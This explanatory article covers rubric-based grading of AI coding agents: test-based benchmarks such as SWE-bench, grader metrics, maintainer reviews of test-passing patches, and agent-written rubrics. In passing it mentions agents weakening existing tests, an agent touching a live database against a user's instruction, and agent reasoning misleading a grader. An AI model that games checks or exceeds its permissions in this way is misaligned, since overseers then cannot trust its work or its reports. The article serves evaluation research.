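# Rubric-based grading of code quality and software engineering agent runs

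## How a rubric grades code

Rubric-based grading means judging work against a written list of criteria. It comes from education, where teachers use it to grade essays and projects. Researchers now apply it to coding agents, programs in which a language model works on a software project by itself, reading files, running commands and editing code until it marks the job as finished. The agent produces a patch, the set of changes it proposes to the project's code. Its trajectory is the full record of the run, including its messages, its commands and their results, and edits it later undid. A rubric can apply to the patch alone or to the whole trajectory. Usually a second language model, called the model grader, checks whether the work meets each criterion.

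### Scoring by tests

Most benchmarks for coding agents instead run tests, which are short programs that call part of the code and check the result. *SWE-bench* (2023) is the best-known example, with 2,294 problems from 12 popular Python projects. Each problem starts from an issue (a bug report or feature request) that a developer has since resolved. The agent receives the text of the issue and the repository (all the project's files) as it stood before the fix. It does not see the tests or the reference patch, which is the change the project merged.

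Two groups of tests then determine whether a patch resolves the issue. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. Tests in the second group already pass on the old code and should still pass afterward, to check that the patch hasn't broken other parts of the project. The issue counts as resolved only if the patch passes every test in both groups, with no partial credit.

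Many of the original problems were unfair to the agents. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of them. Three developers reviewed each problem, and OpenAI discarded it if any of them found a serious fault, such as a vague issue text or a test that would reject valid solutions. This removed 68.3% of the sample. OpenAI released 500 of the remaining problems as SWE-bench Verified, and developers of leading models began to report their scores on it routinely.

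In February 2026 OpenAI stopped doing so, for two reasons given in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). First, an audit of tasks that models often failed found faulty tests in more than half of them. Second, every leading model that OpenAI probed could reproduce the reference patch, or exact details of the problem statement, for at least some tasks, so their training data evidently included part of the benchmark. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own evaluations of models, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken.

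SWE-bench Verified is still useful for checking graders because its public submissions supply many patches for the same task, each with a known test result. Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) used submissions from fifteen systems for this purpose in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*. However, a faulty test can make a grader's correct verdict look like a mistake, and a model that has memorized the reference patch may grade better on this benchmark than it would on a private project.

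Even a sound test covers only behaviour, and only the behaviour that somebody thought to check. Suppose a booking program crashes when it exports the record of a customer who has no phone number. Patch A adds two lines to the function that formats contact details, so that a missing number comes out blank. Patch B copies that forty-line function into the export file, fixes the copy, and renames variables in three files unrelated to exports. Both patches pass every test. But patch B leaves the project with two versions of one function, the original still broken, and a reviewer has to read three files of irrelevant edits to be sure they are harmless. Maintainers, who decide what enters a project, do reject patches that pass all the tests.

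### Criteria, weights and the score

A rubric turns such complaints into items that a grader can check. Each criterion states a single property that the work should have and carries a weight for its importance. The grader gives each criterion a verdict, and the score is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$ and $s_i$ is the verdict on it. With binary verdicts, $s_i$ is 1 if the work meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Graded verdicts also allow values in between, such as 0.5 for a criterion that is half met. Either way, $S$ runs from 0 to 1 as long as all the weights are positive. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) uses binary verdicts and weights of 1 for nice-to-have, 2 for important and 3 for must-have criteria. On the same scale, a rubric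 for the export bug could look like this.

| Criterion | Weight | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The export completes for a customer without a phone number | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| The output for customers who have a number stays the same | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| The patch reuses the existing formatting function instead of copying it | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| The patch edits only files that the fix needs | 1 | 1 | 0 |
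| Existing tests stay as strict as they were | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The weights add up to 10. Patch A meets every criterion and scores 1.0. Patch B meets the two heaviest criteria and one of the lightest, so it scores (3 + 3 + 1) / 10 = 0.7. The two patches had the same test results, but their rubric scores differ, and the criteria Patch B missed explain why.

A weighted sum can hide whether a patch works. A third patch, Patch C, is tidy and edits only the right function, but it guards against an empty phone number when the export actually passes no value at all, so the program still crashes. It fails the first criterion and meets the other four, which gives (3 + 2 + 1 + 1) / 10 = 0.7. That is the same score as the working but messy patch, and only the separate verdicts show which one works. Gerek and colleagues interpret a score of 0.8 as an estimate that the patch satisfies 80% of the rubric's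 requirements, weighted by importance, not as the probability that it passes the tests or the percentage of the task completed.

The wording of a criterion matters as much as its weight. If the third criterion had read "adds the check inside the formatting function", it would have failed a good patch that handles missing numbers earlier, before the export calls that function. This fault is over-specification, which means demanding one particular solution when the task allows others. Tests can have the same fault, such as when they require a function name that the issue never mentions.

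A model grader usually grades a patch by reading it, without running the code. This is much of the method's appeal, since many projects have no usable tests and setting up a machine to run a project can take considerable work. However, some defects show up only when the code runs, and a high score does not rule those out.

### Where the method comes from

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, uses three levels of detail from educational assessment. A holistic judgement is one overall mark. An analytic rubric gives a separate mark for each of several dimensions, such as clarity or accuracy. An atomic rubric reduces every item to a yes-or-no question. In the early 2020s, automatic grading of language models relied on holistic marks, which show little about what went wrong. Several large atomic rubrics followed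 in 2025.

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), one of the earliest rubric-based benchmarks to deal with code, asked agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. The team wrote each rubric with one of that paper's authors. Each rubric is a tree that divides the replication into smaller and smaller parts, ending in pass-or-fail criteria, of which there are 8,316 across the 20 papers. The score of each part is the weighted average of the scores just below it, so the formula above applies at every level. A human expert needed tens of hours to grade a single attempt, so the team built a model grader. They checked it against human grades with the F1 score, which penalises both wrongly granted and wrongly withheld passes. Their best grader scored 0.83, where 1 is perfect and random verdicts scored 0.49.

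HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, appeared a month later and did more to make the format familiar. Chen and colleagues report that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 dialogues, or roughly ten for each. It also uses negative weights to subtract points for bad behaviour. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reprints some criteria for a question about neck pain from leaning over a phone. An answer earns 9 points for direct instruction on relieving the strain and 6 for suggesting calls instead of texting, and it loses 5 if it doesn't recommend professional help for numbness or other symptoms that develop. The score is the total points divided by the sum of the positive weights. If these three items were the whole rubric, an answer with both pieces of advice but no recommendation to seek help would score (9 + 6 − 5) / 15 = 0.67, and an answer with none of the three recommendations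 would score −5 / 15 = −0.33.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, July 2025) used the weighted score as a reward for training models by reinforcement learning in medicine and science. A language model wrote 7 to 20 rubric items for each question, working from a reference answer. In a second version, the grader read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single mark from 1 to 10, rather than giving separate verdicts to be added up. That version performed best overall in their experiments, though Gunjal and colleagues acknowledge that the explicit sum is easier to interpret. The explicit sum has remained attractive for code because a developer who learns that a patch scored 0.7 will want to know which criteria it failed. *Agentic Rubrics*, which Gunjal later co-wrote with Raghavendra, uses the explicit sum.

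### Choices in designing a rubric

Graders that share this formula can still behave quite differently, largely depending on who wrote the criteria and what the writer knew. Experts have knowledge that is hard to get any other way, but they are slow, and each PaperBench rubric took several weeks. A model can write a rubric in minutes, and Raghavendra and colleagues put the cost at about $0.25 per task. The compromise is to have people correct a model's draft. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (2025) uses this approach for patches that fix bugs, with developers revising each draft before anyone grades with it.

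A single rubric for all tasks only has to be written once, whereas task-specific rubrics have to be written for each task. A single rubric also applies the same criteria everywhere, which makes it easy to compare scores across tasks, but it can't include anything specific to one task, such as the missing phone number. Gunjal and colleagues compared the two approaches by training one model on a fixed list of generic criteria (such as whether a response is concise and whether its information is correct) and others on rubrics written for each question. The model trained on the generic list did worse, which they attribute to the requirements and common errors the list missed. However, task-specific rubrics differ in length and strictness, so a 0.7 on one task may not represent the same quality as a 0.7 on another.

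A writer who sees only the issue text has to guess how the project is built, and tends to produce vague criteria like "changes the right part of the code". With access to the repository, the writer can name the actual functions and files. Whether the writer should also see the reference patch is harder to decide. The patch shows what a working fix involves, including requirements missing from the issue text, but the writer may then treat one developer's choices as requirements and over-specify the rubric. Raghavendra and colleagues hide the patch. Gerek and colleagues reveal only how many lines it changes, and use that number to set the length of the rubric. In the human-in-the-loop study, the model that drafts the rubric is given the whole fix, so the developers who revise the rubric have to catch anything the model copied too literally.

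A grader can judge the patch alone or the record of the agent's whole run, called the trajectory. The patch is short and is what a project would merge, but if the agent touched a live database after the user told it not to, the patch may show no trace of it. Chen and colleagues also grade the process to catch correct results that rest on faulty reasoning. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore applies a fixed set of 24 behavioural features to the whole interaction between agent and user. Raghavendra and colleagues deliberately withhold the trajectory from their grader, citing earlier work in which an agent's written reasoning swayed the verdict on its patch. An agent that sounds confident can mislead a grader that only reads.

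### Measuring a grader

Studies of these graders often report three statistics. The first, Best@K, measures how useful a grader is for choosing among patches. An agent attempts each task K times, the grader picks the patch with the highest score, and Best@K is the share of tasks that the picked patches resolve. Suppose there are four tasks with three patches each. Two patches resolve the first task, one resolves the second, one resolves the third, and none resolves the fourth. Random picks would resolve a third of the tasks on average, and perfect picks would resolve 75%. A grader that picks correctly on the first two tasks and wrongly on the third has a Best@3 of 50%. That score means little without the random and perfect results for comparison, because it depends on how good the patches were. Best@K also doesn't reflect how the grader ranked the patches below its first choice.

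AUROC is the probability that a grader scores a randomly chosen resolved patch above a randomly chosen unresolved one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two resolved patches score 0.9 and 0.6, and three unresolved ones score 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3. The patch at 0.9 outscores all three unresolved patches, while the resolved patch at 0.6 outscores one and ties with another. The total is 4.5 out of 6 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving them all would not change it.

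A study can compute AUROC within each task or over all patches at once, and the choice matters a great deal. A grader that scored every patch high on easy tasks and low on hard ones could get a good pooled AUROC without being able to tell apart two patches for the same task. Gerek and colleagues compute AUROC for each task and average the results, which removes this problem but leaves out every task where all the patches passed or all failed.

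Cohen's kappa compares two sets of verdicts, for example a model's and an engineer's, and corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance. Imagine 100 verdicts on which the model and the engineer each say "met" 80 times. They agree on 70 criteria that are met and on 10 that are not, so $p_o$ is 0.8, which sounds respectable. But two raters who said "met" 80% of the time at random would agree at a rate of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Kappa is therefore (0.8 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. If each had said "met" only half the time, the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6. Since most patches meet most criteria in many rubrics, raw agreement can flatter a grader badly.

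Kappa can also compare two gradings of the same work by the same grader. It then measures repeatability, not accuracy. If patch B edits files that the fix doesn't need, a grader that declares five times out of five that it "edits only files that the fix needs" is perfectly repeatable and wrong every time. Poor repeatability does show that some verdicts are wrong, because when a grader gives two different binary verdicts on the same criterion and the same patch, at least one must be incorrect. When a model writes the rubric, results can vary because the grader is inconsistent or because the criteria change. Gerek and colleagues first grade the same patches several times against one fixed rubric to isolate the grader's inconsistency, then have the rubric written afresh to include changes in the criteria. A study that reports only repeatability under a fixed rubric can make a score look steadier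 than it would be if somebody ran the whole procedure again.

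## What maintainers reject in patches that pass their tests

A code quality score should agree with the verdicts of a project's maintainers, who either merge a patch or ask for changes. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, had maintainers review AI-written patches that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half of them. Only four maintainers reviewed the patches, but their decisions give rubric writers a human standard to aim at.

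### How the reviews worked

METR recruited the four maintainers by cold email. Two maintain scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one maintains Sphinx (which generates documentation) and one maintains pytest (a testing tool). They earned an hourly wage, plus a bonus if their peers rated their reviews as high quality. Together they reviewed 296 AI-written patches, and the study covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The patches came from runs that Epoch AI had already published for five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

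The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally would, in private copies of each project as it stood before the fix. The researchers first removed stray debugging files from the patches, because the agents had no instructions to clean up. They sent the patches out in waves, with no two patches for the same issue in one wave. The maintainers knew that people had written some of the patches, but not which ones. They accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave the main reason for any rejection. They also estimated each patch's progress toward a mergeable state, from 0 to 100%.

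METR's review differed from an ordinary one in two ways. The automated checks that projects usually run on every new patch did not work on such old versions of the code, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed a set of tests and asked them to judge the rest by reading. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, because the agents had no instructions to write any. This favours the agents, since maintainers would normally hold missing tests against a patch.

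The researchers counted patches that failed the benchmark's tests as rejected, without a review. This would be unfair to the agents if the tests often rejected good patches, so the maintainers checked 31 failing patches covering 27 issues. They found that the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one issue. However, the researchers did not pick those patches at random, and OpenAI's audit of the benchmark raised much more doubt about its tests.

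### Noise in the maintainers' own decisions

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written reference patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68%. Most of the rejected patches came close. The average human patch scored 90% for progress toward a merge, and about 85% of the human patches scored at least 80%. METR concludes that the last details before a merge are partly a matter of taste. Engineers in the human-in-the-loop study also agreed poorly with one another when they graded patches without a shared rubric.

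The researchers corrected for this noise by dividing every merge rate by 0.68. Suppose an agent's patches pass the tests on 55% of tasks and maintainers accept them on 20%, a gap of 35 points. The correction raises the merge rate to 29%, which narrows the gap to 26 points. The test score stays at 55% because every human patch passes the tests. These figures are invented but close to the real averages. METR reports a gap of 34.9 points before the correction and 24.2 points (standard error 2.7) after it.

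The correction also explains why accounts of the study differ. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) reports that maintainers would reject between half and two-thirds of test-passing patches, depending on the model, which matches the uncorrected rates. METR's figure of "roughly half" is corrected for the noise.

Dividing by 0.68 is a rough correction. It assumes that maintainers reject good patches from agents exactly as often as they reject merged patches from people, and that they never accept a bad patch. The 68% also comes from only 47 patches, so it has a sampling error of about 13 points either way, which METR's error bars don't include. In the example above, a baseline of 55% would raise the corrected merge rate to 36%, and a baseline of 81% would lower it to 25%. Both are well below the test score of 55%, so a gap remains, though its exact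 size is uncertain.

Taste alone doesn't explain the gap, though Simon Ritter of Azul, a company that makes a Java platform, told LeadDev that good or bad style comes down to the maintainer's opinion. Taste alone would have affected human and agent patches about equally, but the same reviewers, without being told which were which, accepted 68% of the human patches and only a third to a half of the agents' test-passing ones.

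A better objection is that the reviewers may have guessed whether a human or an AI wrote each patch. They could have recognised a patch that their own project had merged, or spotted habits typical of AI-written code. Either would exaggerate the gap if reviewers accepted more human patches because they recognised them, or fewer agent patches out of prejudice. Seeing the same issue repeatedly doesn't seem to have biased the reviews, as the researchers found no sign that maintainers became harsher or more lenient in later waves.

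The corrected gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the difference between their gaps may come from the reviewers rather than the projects. METR also estimated that merge rates were rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. With only the models that led the field when they came out, that estimate falls to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, so it can't support any claim about the trend.

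### Reasons for rejection

The maintainers sorted their rejections into three main categories: core functionality failures, where the patch had bugs or did not properly fix the issue; breaking other code, where it damaged something unrelated; and code quality, which covered verbose code, departures from the project's standards and similar complaints. METR charted the shares without giving percentages, but Ritter reads the chart in LeadDev as showing that damage to other code was rarely the reason. Functional errors were more common. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to them.

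The reasons for rejection varied by model. Test pass rates rose sharply between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more functional errors in patches that had passed. Claude Opus 4 had only a few more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its patches passed the tests and failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 did substantially worse than the Anthropic models.

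Stricter tests would catch some of the functional errors. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes SWE-ABS, a project that wrote additional tests for SWE-bench Verified. Those tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed the original ones, or about 20%. In 53 of the 500 tasks, the SWE-ABS team found that its new tests required behaviour specific to the reference patch, and it had to revise or remove those tests before counting. A rubric therefore needs to cover functional correctness as well as style, but its functional criteria can be over-specified in the same way.

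### An earlier review with five criteria

The maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection, so a patch with a bug, no documentation and clumsy code would be counted under only one of those faults. A smaller study that METR published in August 2025 recorded every kind of fault separately. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects, 15 from stdlib-js (a JavaScript library) and 3 from hypothesis (a Python testing tool). The agent passed the original developers' tests in 38% of its runs (±19 points).

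METR researchers, who do not maintain these projects, then reviewed one randomly chosen run for each of 15 tasks. They used what amounts to a rubric of five unweighted binary criteria, and a patch had to meet all five to count as ready to merge. None of the 15 patches did, including the four that passed the tests.

| Fault | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed the tests (4) |
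|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Major parts lack adequate tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below the project's standard | 89% | 75% |
| Linting, formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality faults, such as verbose or brittle code | 64% | 50% |

The last column covers only four patches, so 25% is a single patch. Still, apart from core functionality, the faults were about as common in patches that passed the tests as in those that failed. Every patch had at least three of the five faults. Formatting errors were widespread even though the agent had been instructed to run the project's linting steps (automatic checks for style and common mistakes). The researchers guessed that a person would need 26 minutes on average to bring a test-passing patch up to standard. The original developers had needed 1.3 hours on average to complete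 the tasks.

One task asked for a function that cuts a string by visible characters, so that an emoji stored as several units counts as one. The agent's version passed all 26 tests, but the agent wrote new code to count visible characters instead of using the project's existing function. It also added redundant type checks, and its tests, documentation and formatting fell short. Much like Patch B in the booking example, the patch works but leaves the project with more code to maintain.

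In another task, the agent's function returned its input list, while the human version returned nothing. The issue did not specify which was correct, and the researchers did not count the difference as a fault. Someone writing a rubric directly from the human patch could easily have counted it as one.

All four test-passing patches in the August study lacked adequate tests, a fault that METR asked its maintainers to overlook in the later study. The later tasks were also much smaller, with human patches that changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in the August study. The maintainers might well have accepted even fewer patches on larger tasks and under ordinary rules.

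### Which complaints can become criteria

Most of these complaints can be turned into criteria, though having a model read the patch is not always the best way to check them. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, that uses several kinds of check. More than 20 open-source developers wrote its tasks and criteria for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The table below pairs the complaints from METR's two studies with possible criteria and suitable checks, several of which FrontierCode uses.

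| Complaint | Possible criterion | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The patch doesn't fix the issue | The behaviour described in the issue now occurs | Run tests, adapted if necessary to the names the patch uses |
| It breaks other code | Everything that worked before still works | Run the project's existing tests |
| It lacks proper tests | The new tests fail on the old code | Run the agent's tests on the old code |
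| It breaks formatting rules | The project's linter reports no errors | Run the linter |
| It lacks documentation | Each new public function has an entry in the project's usual format | A model grader reads the patch |
| It repeats existing code | The patch calls the project's own counting function | A model grader reads the patch and the repository |
| It changes too much | The edits stay within the files the task needs | Compare the list of changed files with a limit |

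FrontierCode also divides its criteria into blockers, which a patch must meet for a maintainer to merge it, and non-blockers, which affect only the score. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. This rule avoids the problem in the booking example, where Patch C scored 0.7 even though the program still crashed.

Blockers can concern quality as well as function. One task required a helper that prints all of a program's warnings. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the helper for the first line and sent the rest directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, but if a developer later changes where the helper sends its warnings, the remaining lines will still go to the error output. Lu and colleagues treat this as grounds for rejection. Another maintainer might only have asked for a correction, and METR's 68% shows how much depends on who reviews the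 patch. Each task's author checks that such criteria aren't too narrow by trying to write a valid solution that the rubric would wrongly fail, and also tries to write a bad one that it would wrongly pass.

Some reasons for rejecting a patch don't belong in a rubric. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) examined pull requests (patches submitted for review) that maintainers had marked as low-grade AI output. Some maintainers cited an incorrect fix or a breach of the contribution guidelines. Others opposed AI-written code on principle or said only that the patch looked AI-generated, and most closed the request without comment. A project can decide who may contribute, but a grader can't judge the code from that rule. METR's blinding kept most such reasons out of its data, so its verdicts are a better standard for quality than the raw record of accepted and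 rejected pull requests.

### Newer models and later evidence

The agents in METR's study date from mid-2024 to late 2025. Each had a single attempt at a task, whereas a human contributor would normally read the maintainer's comments and revise the patch. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents couldn't produce mergeable work, and it thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. The Decoder reports that Joel Becker, who co-wrote the study, expects progress to close gaps of this size quickly.

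FrontierCode provides the closest evidence on 2026 models. Its prompts include each project's rules for testing, linting and style, which are the kind of instructions METR had in mind. Even so, the top model in the first edition in June, Claude Opus 4.8, scored only 34.3% on the 100 hardest of the 150 tasks. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October, has larger tasks and stricter criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% on it and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%, compared with 54.6% and 53.3% on version 1.1.

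According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page, each of these numbers is an average over five runs of a weighted score that drops to zero when a patch fails a blocker, so none of them is a merge rate. The tasks are deliberately hard, and maintainers wrote the criteria but did not review each patch. Cognition also sells its own coding agent. The results suggest that instructions alone have not removed the problem, but they can't show whether the gap METR reported has narrowed.

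FrontierCode 2.0 also casts some doubt on merged human patches as a standard. In 80% of its tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally merged, and Cognition says its reviews often found subtle problems in the original changes. METR's maintainers may have been right to reject some of the human patches they declined.

Maintainers also merge agents' patches that later need repair. Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, compared 6,774 merged pull requests from five coding agents with 5,044 human ones from the same projects and period. The odds of a later fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' work. Wang and colleagues train their critic partly on whether a pull request was merged and partly on how much of the code survives, a measure that can reflect some of these later repairs.

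## Rubrics written by an agent to choose among patches

FrontierCode's developers spent over 40 hours on each task, which is too long to repeat for every issue in a project. Raghavendra and colleagues at Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers, had an agent write the rubrics instead. In January 2026 they reported that using these rubrics to choose among 16 attempts yielded a working patch more often than any rival method they tried. The rubrics also gave low scores to some patches that had passed every test, sometimes for reasons a maintainer might agree with, but no maintainer checked those scores.

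### How the agent writes a rubric

The rubric agent starts with the issue text and a copy of the repository as it stood before the fix. It works through SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model search, read and edit files and run shell commands. The agent is prompted to explore the code, think about how someone might solve the task, and save a list of weighted criteria to a file, without solving the task itself. In the main experiments the agent was Claude Sonnet 4.5, with at most 30 turns per task. It could read the project's existing tests, but not the benchmark's hidden tests or the project's version history.

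The agent is prompted to write criteria on four axes. The examples below come from the rubric for a bug in Matplotlib, a plotting library. The bug stopped users from storing a figure for later use after aligning its labels.

| Axis | Criteria | What they cover | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| File change | 4–8 | Edits are small, in the right place and sufficient | The patch touches no files beyond three named ones |
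| Spec alignment | 3–6 | The patch does what the issue asks | Storing a figure with aligned labels raises no error |
| Integrity | 3–6 | The patch doesn't weaken tests or make needless sweeping changes | Existing tests for storing figures stay as strict |
| Runtime | 3–6 | The code should behave correctly when it runs | Labels are still aligned after the figure is loaded again |

Each criterion has to make sense on its own and name actual files, functions or values, because the grader will see the issue, the patch and the rubric, but not the repository. This makes criteria easier to grade, but also more likely to be too specific. To name the function that a patch should change, the agent must first guess where the fix belongs.

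GPT-5, on its low reasoning setting, then grades each patch on each criterion. It does not run anything at this stage, so even its verdicts on the runtime criteria are predictions from reading the code.

### Choosing one patch out of sixteen

Raghavendra and colleagues collected 16 patches for each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified from Qwen3-32B, and another 16 from Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B. Both are fairly small models from Alibaba that anyone can download. Every method then chose from the same patches. The table gives Best@16, the percentage of tasks resolved.

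| Method | How it chooses | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Picks any patch | 22.6 | 39.6 |
| Self-consistency | Picks the patch whose text is most like the other 15 | 33.2 | 47.6 |
| Agentic tests | Sonnet 4.5 writes at least ten test cases, which run on every patch | 33.6 | 49.0 |
| Agentic patch similarity | Sonnet 4.5 writes its own fix, and GPT-5 rates each patch's likeness to it from 1 to 5 | 35.0 | 49.6 |
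| Patch classifier | GPT-5 reads the issue and the patch and estimates whether the patch is correct | 37.1 | 50.2 |
| Agentic rubrics | GPT-5 grades each patch against Sonnet 4.5's rubric | 40.6 | 54.2 |
| Perfect choice | Picks a working patch whenever there is one | 51.4 | 65.6 |

With Qwen3-32B, 257 tasks had at least one working patch out of 16, and choosing by rubric gave a working one for 203 of them. That is 63% of the way from random to perfect choice, compared with 50% for the patch classifier. With Qwen3-Coder, the figures are 56% for the rubrics and 41% for the classifier.

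The rubrics beat the patch classifier by 3.5 points with one model and 4.0 with the other, or about 18 and 20 tasks out of 500. Each score for Qwen3-Coder has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The paper doesn't report the error on the difference between two methods, which is probably smaller than two separate errors would imply because both methods chose from the same patches. The rubrics ranked first with both models, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole lead, though its size is uncertain.

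A grader that only reads code beat tests that run it. Tests written by a model have to both run without errors and separate good patches from bad ones, and a test that every patch passes doesn't help in choosing. Comparing patches with Sonnet 4.5's own fix gives a low mark to a correct patch that takes another approach. That method also has only five possible marks for 16 patches, so it must produce many ties, whereas a rubric with 20 weighted criteria can make finer distinctions. Raghavendra and colleagues got better results by combining the agent's tests with its rubrics than by using either alone.

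The experiment is useful for comparing graders, but a developer who only wanted a working fix could ask Sonnet 4.5 for one, since it is a far better programmer than either Qwen model. The Qwen models' mistakes may also be easier to spot than those of a leading agent. Gerek and colleagues later tried the same method on patches from fifteen systems, some of them much stronger than the Qwen models.

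### Cost per task

Writing a rubric cost an average of $0.245 per task, and grading cost $0.003 per patch, so choosing among 16 patches came to $0.293. The agent's tests came to $0.515 and its own fixes to $0.736. The fixes were expensive partly because the agent needed up to 50 turns to produce usable ones. (The cost comparison also puts the Best@16 of patch similarity on Qwen3-32B at 36.6% instead of 35.0%, which doesn't change the ranking of the three agentic methods.)

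*Agentic Rubrics* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), a blog post about the study, describes the rubric as a one-time investment that pays off every time somebody reuses the task. Tests benefit even more from reuse because running them cost about $0.001 per patch. On these figures, they become cheaper than rubrics after roughly 127 patches for the same task. A training run that revisits each task many times could exceed that number.

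However, these costs don't include the work of getting a project to run, which had already been done for SWE-bench Verified. Rubrics avoid that work, but the patch classifier also avoids it and doesn't need a rubric.

### What access to the repository adds

Raghavendra and colleagues also had Sonnet 4.5 write rubrics from the issue text alone, to find out whether exploring the code was worthwhile. They print two pairs of criteria for comparison, one about a parser that mishandled comparisons such as "less than" and the other about the display of keyboard keys in documentation.

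| Without the repository | With the repository |
|---|---|
| "Targets code paths handling relational operators in the parser without touching unrelated operators" | "Adds a visit_Compare method to EvaluateFalseTransformer class" |
| "Modifies the kbd role implementation file that contains HTML generation logic" | "Modifies KeyboardTransform class in transforms.py" |

A grader can check the criteria on the right by looking for a name in the patch. To check the ones on the left, it has to know which code handles comparisons or generates the HTML, and it can't look that up without the repository. If it gives the patch the benefit of the doubt, it will pass a patch that changes the wrong place.

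When rubrics were written without access to the repository, Best@16 fell by 4.0 points to 36.6% for Qwen3-32B and by 1.4 points to 52.8% for Qwen3-Coder. For Qwen3-32B, these rubrics did slightly worse than the patch classifier, which uses no rubric. For Qwen3-Coder, they still beat the classifier by 2.6 points, so most of the gain over it came from having a rubric, and exploring the code added only about seven solved tasks. The paper calls exploration "essential", which fits the Qwen3-32B result much better than the Qwen3-Coder result.

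The specific criteria are also more likely to be over-specified, since a correct patch without a `visit_Compare` method would fail the first criterion on the right. Best@16 measures only the net result of the two effects, so it can't separate them.

### The model that writes and the model that grades

The choice of rubric writer matters much more than the choice of grader. On Qwen3-Coder's patches, rubrics by Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro all gave a Best@16 of about 54%. Those by Qwen3-Coder itself and by Meta's Code World Model gave about 45%, and those by Qwen3-32B about 43%, only a few points better than random choice.

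Some of that difference comes from invalid rubric files. Qwen3-32B produced a valid rubric on only 74.6% of tasks, and on the rest every patch scored zero, so the scores gave no basis for choosing among them. But even if choices on those tasks were only as good as random, its valid rubrics still reached only about 44%, so most of the weakness must be in the criteria themselves.

Stronger models often write longer rubrics. Sonnet 4.5 averaged more than 20 criteria per task, about twice as many as Qwen3-32B. In their blog post, Raghavendra and colleagues argue that detail helps separate similar patches, since a 22-item rubric can distinguish a patch that meets 18 criteria from one that meets 15, while a five-item rubric might give both the same score. Length can't fully explain the stronger models' results, though, because Gemini 3 Pro wrote much shorter rubrics and did just as well.

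Changing the grader made little difference. With Sonnet 4.5's rubrics, the smaller GPT-5-mini scored 52.6%, and GPT-5 scored 54.2%, 54.3% and 55.0% at low, medium and high reasoning. The standard errors are about 2.2 points, so these results don't establish that any setting is better than another. They do suggest that deciding what to check is the difficult part. However, all four graders are from the GPT-5 family, and a grader from another company might do better or worse.

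Raghavendra and colleagues tested whether a small model could learn to write good rubrics by training Qwen3-32B on 2,000 records of Sonnet 4.5 exploring a repository and writing a rubric. For comparison, they trained another copy to predict directly whether a patch passes the tests, using 4,696 patches with known results. The rubric writer led to clearly better choices of patch than the classifier, and it also improved on the untrained model. Its rubric files had fewer errors, and their structure came to resemble Sonnet 4.5's.

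This is encouraging for anyone who can't pay for a leading model on every task. But the comparison may be slightly uneven, because the trained classifier worked without another model, whereas a rubric needs a grader. GPT-5 did the grading in the other experiments. If it also graded here, part of the rubric writer's advantage came from a much stronger model.

### Repeatability

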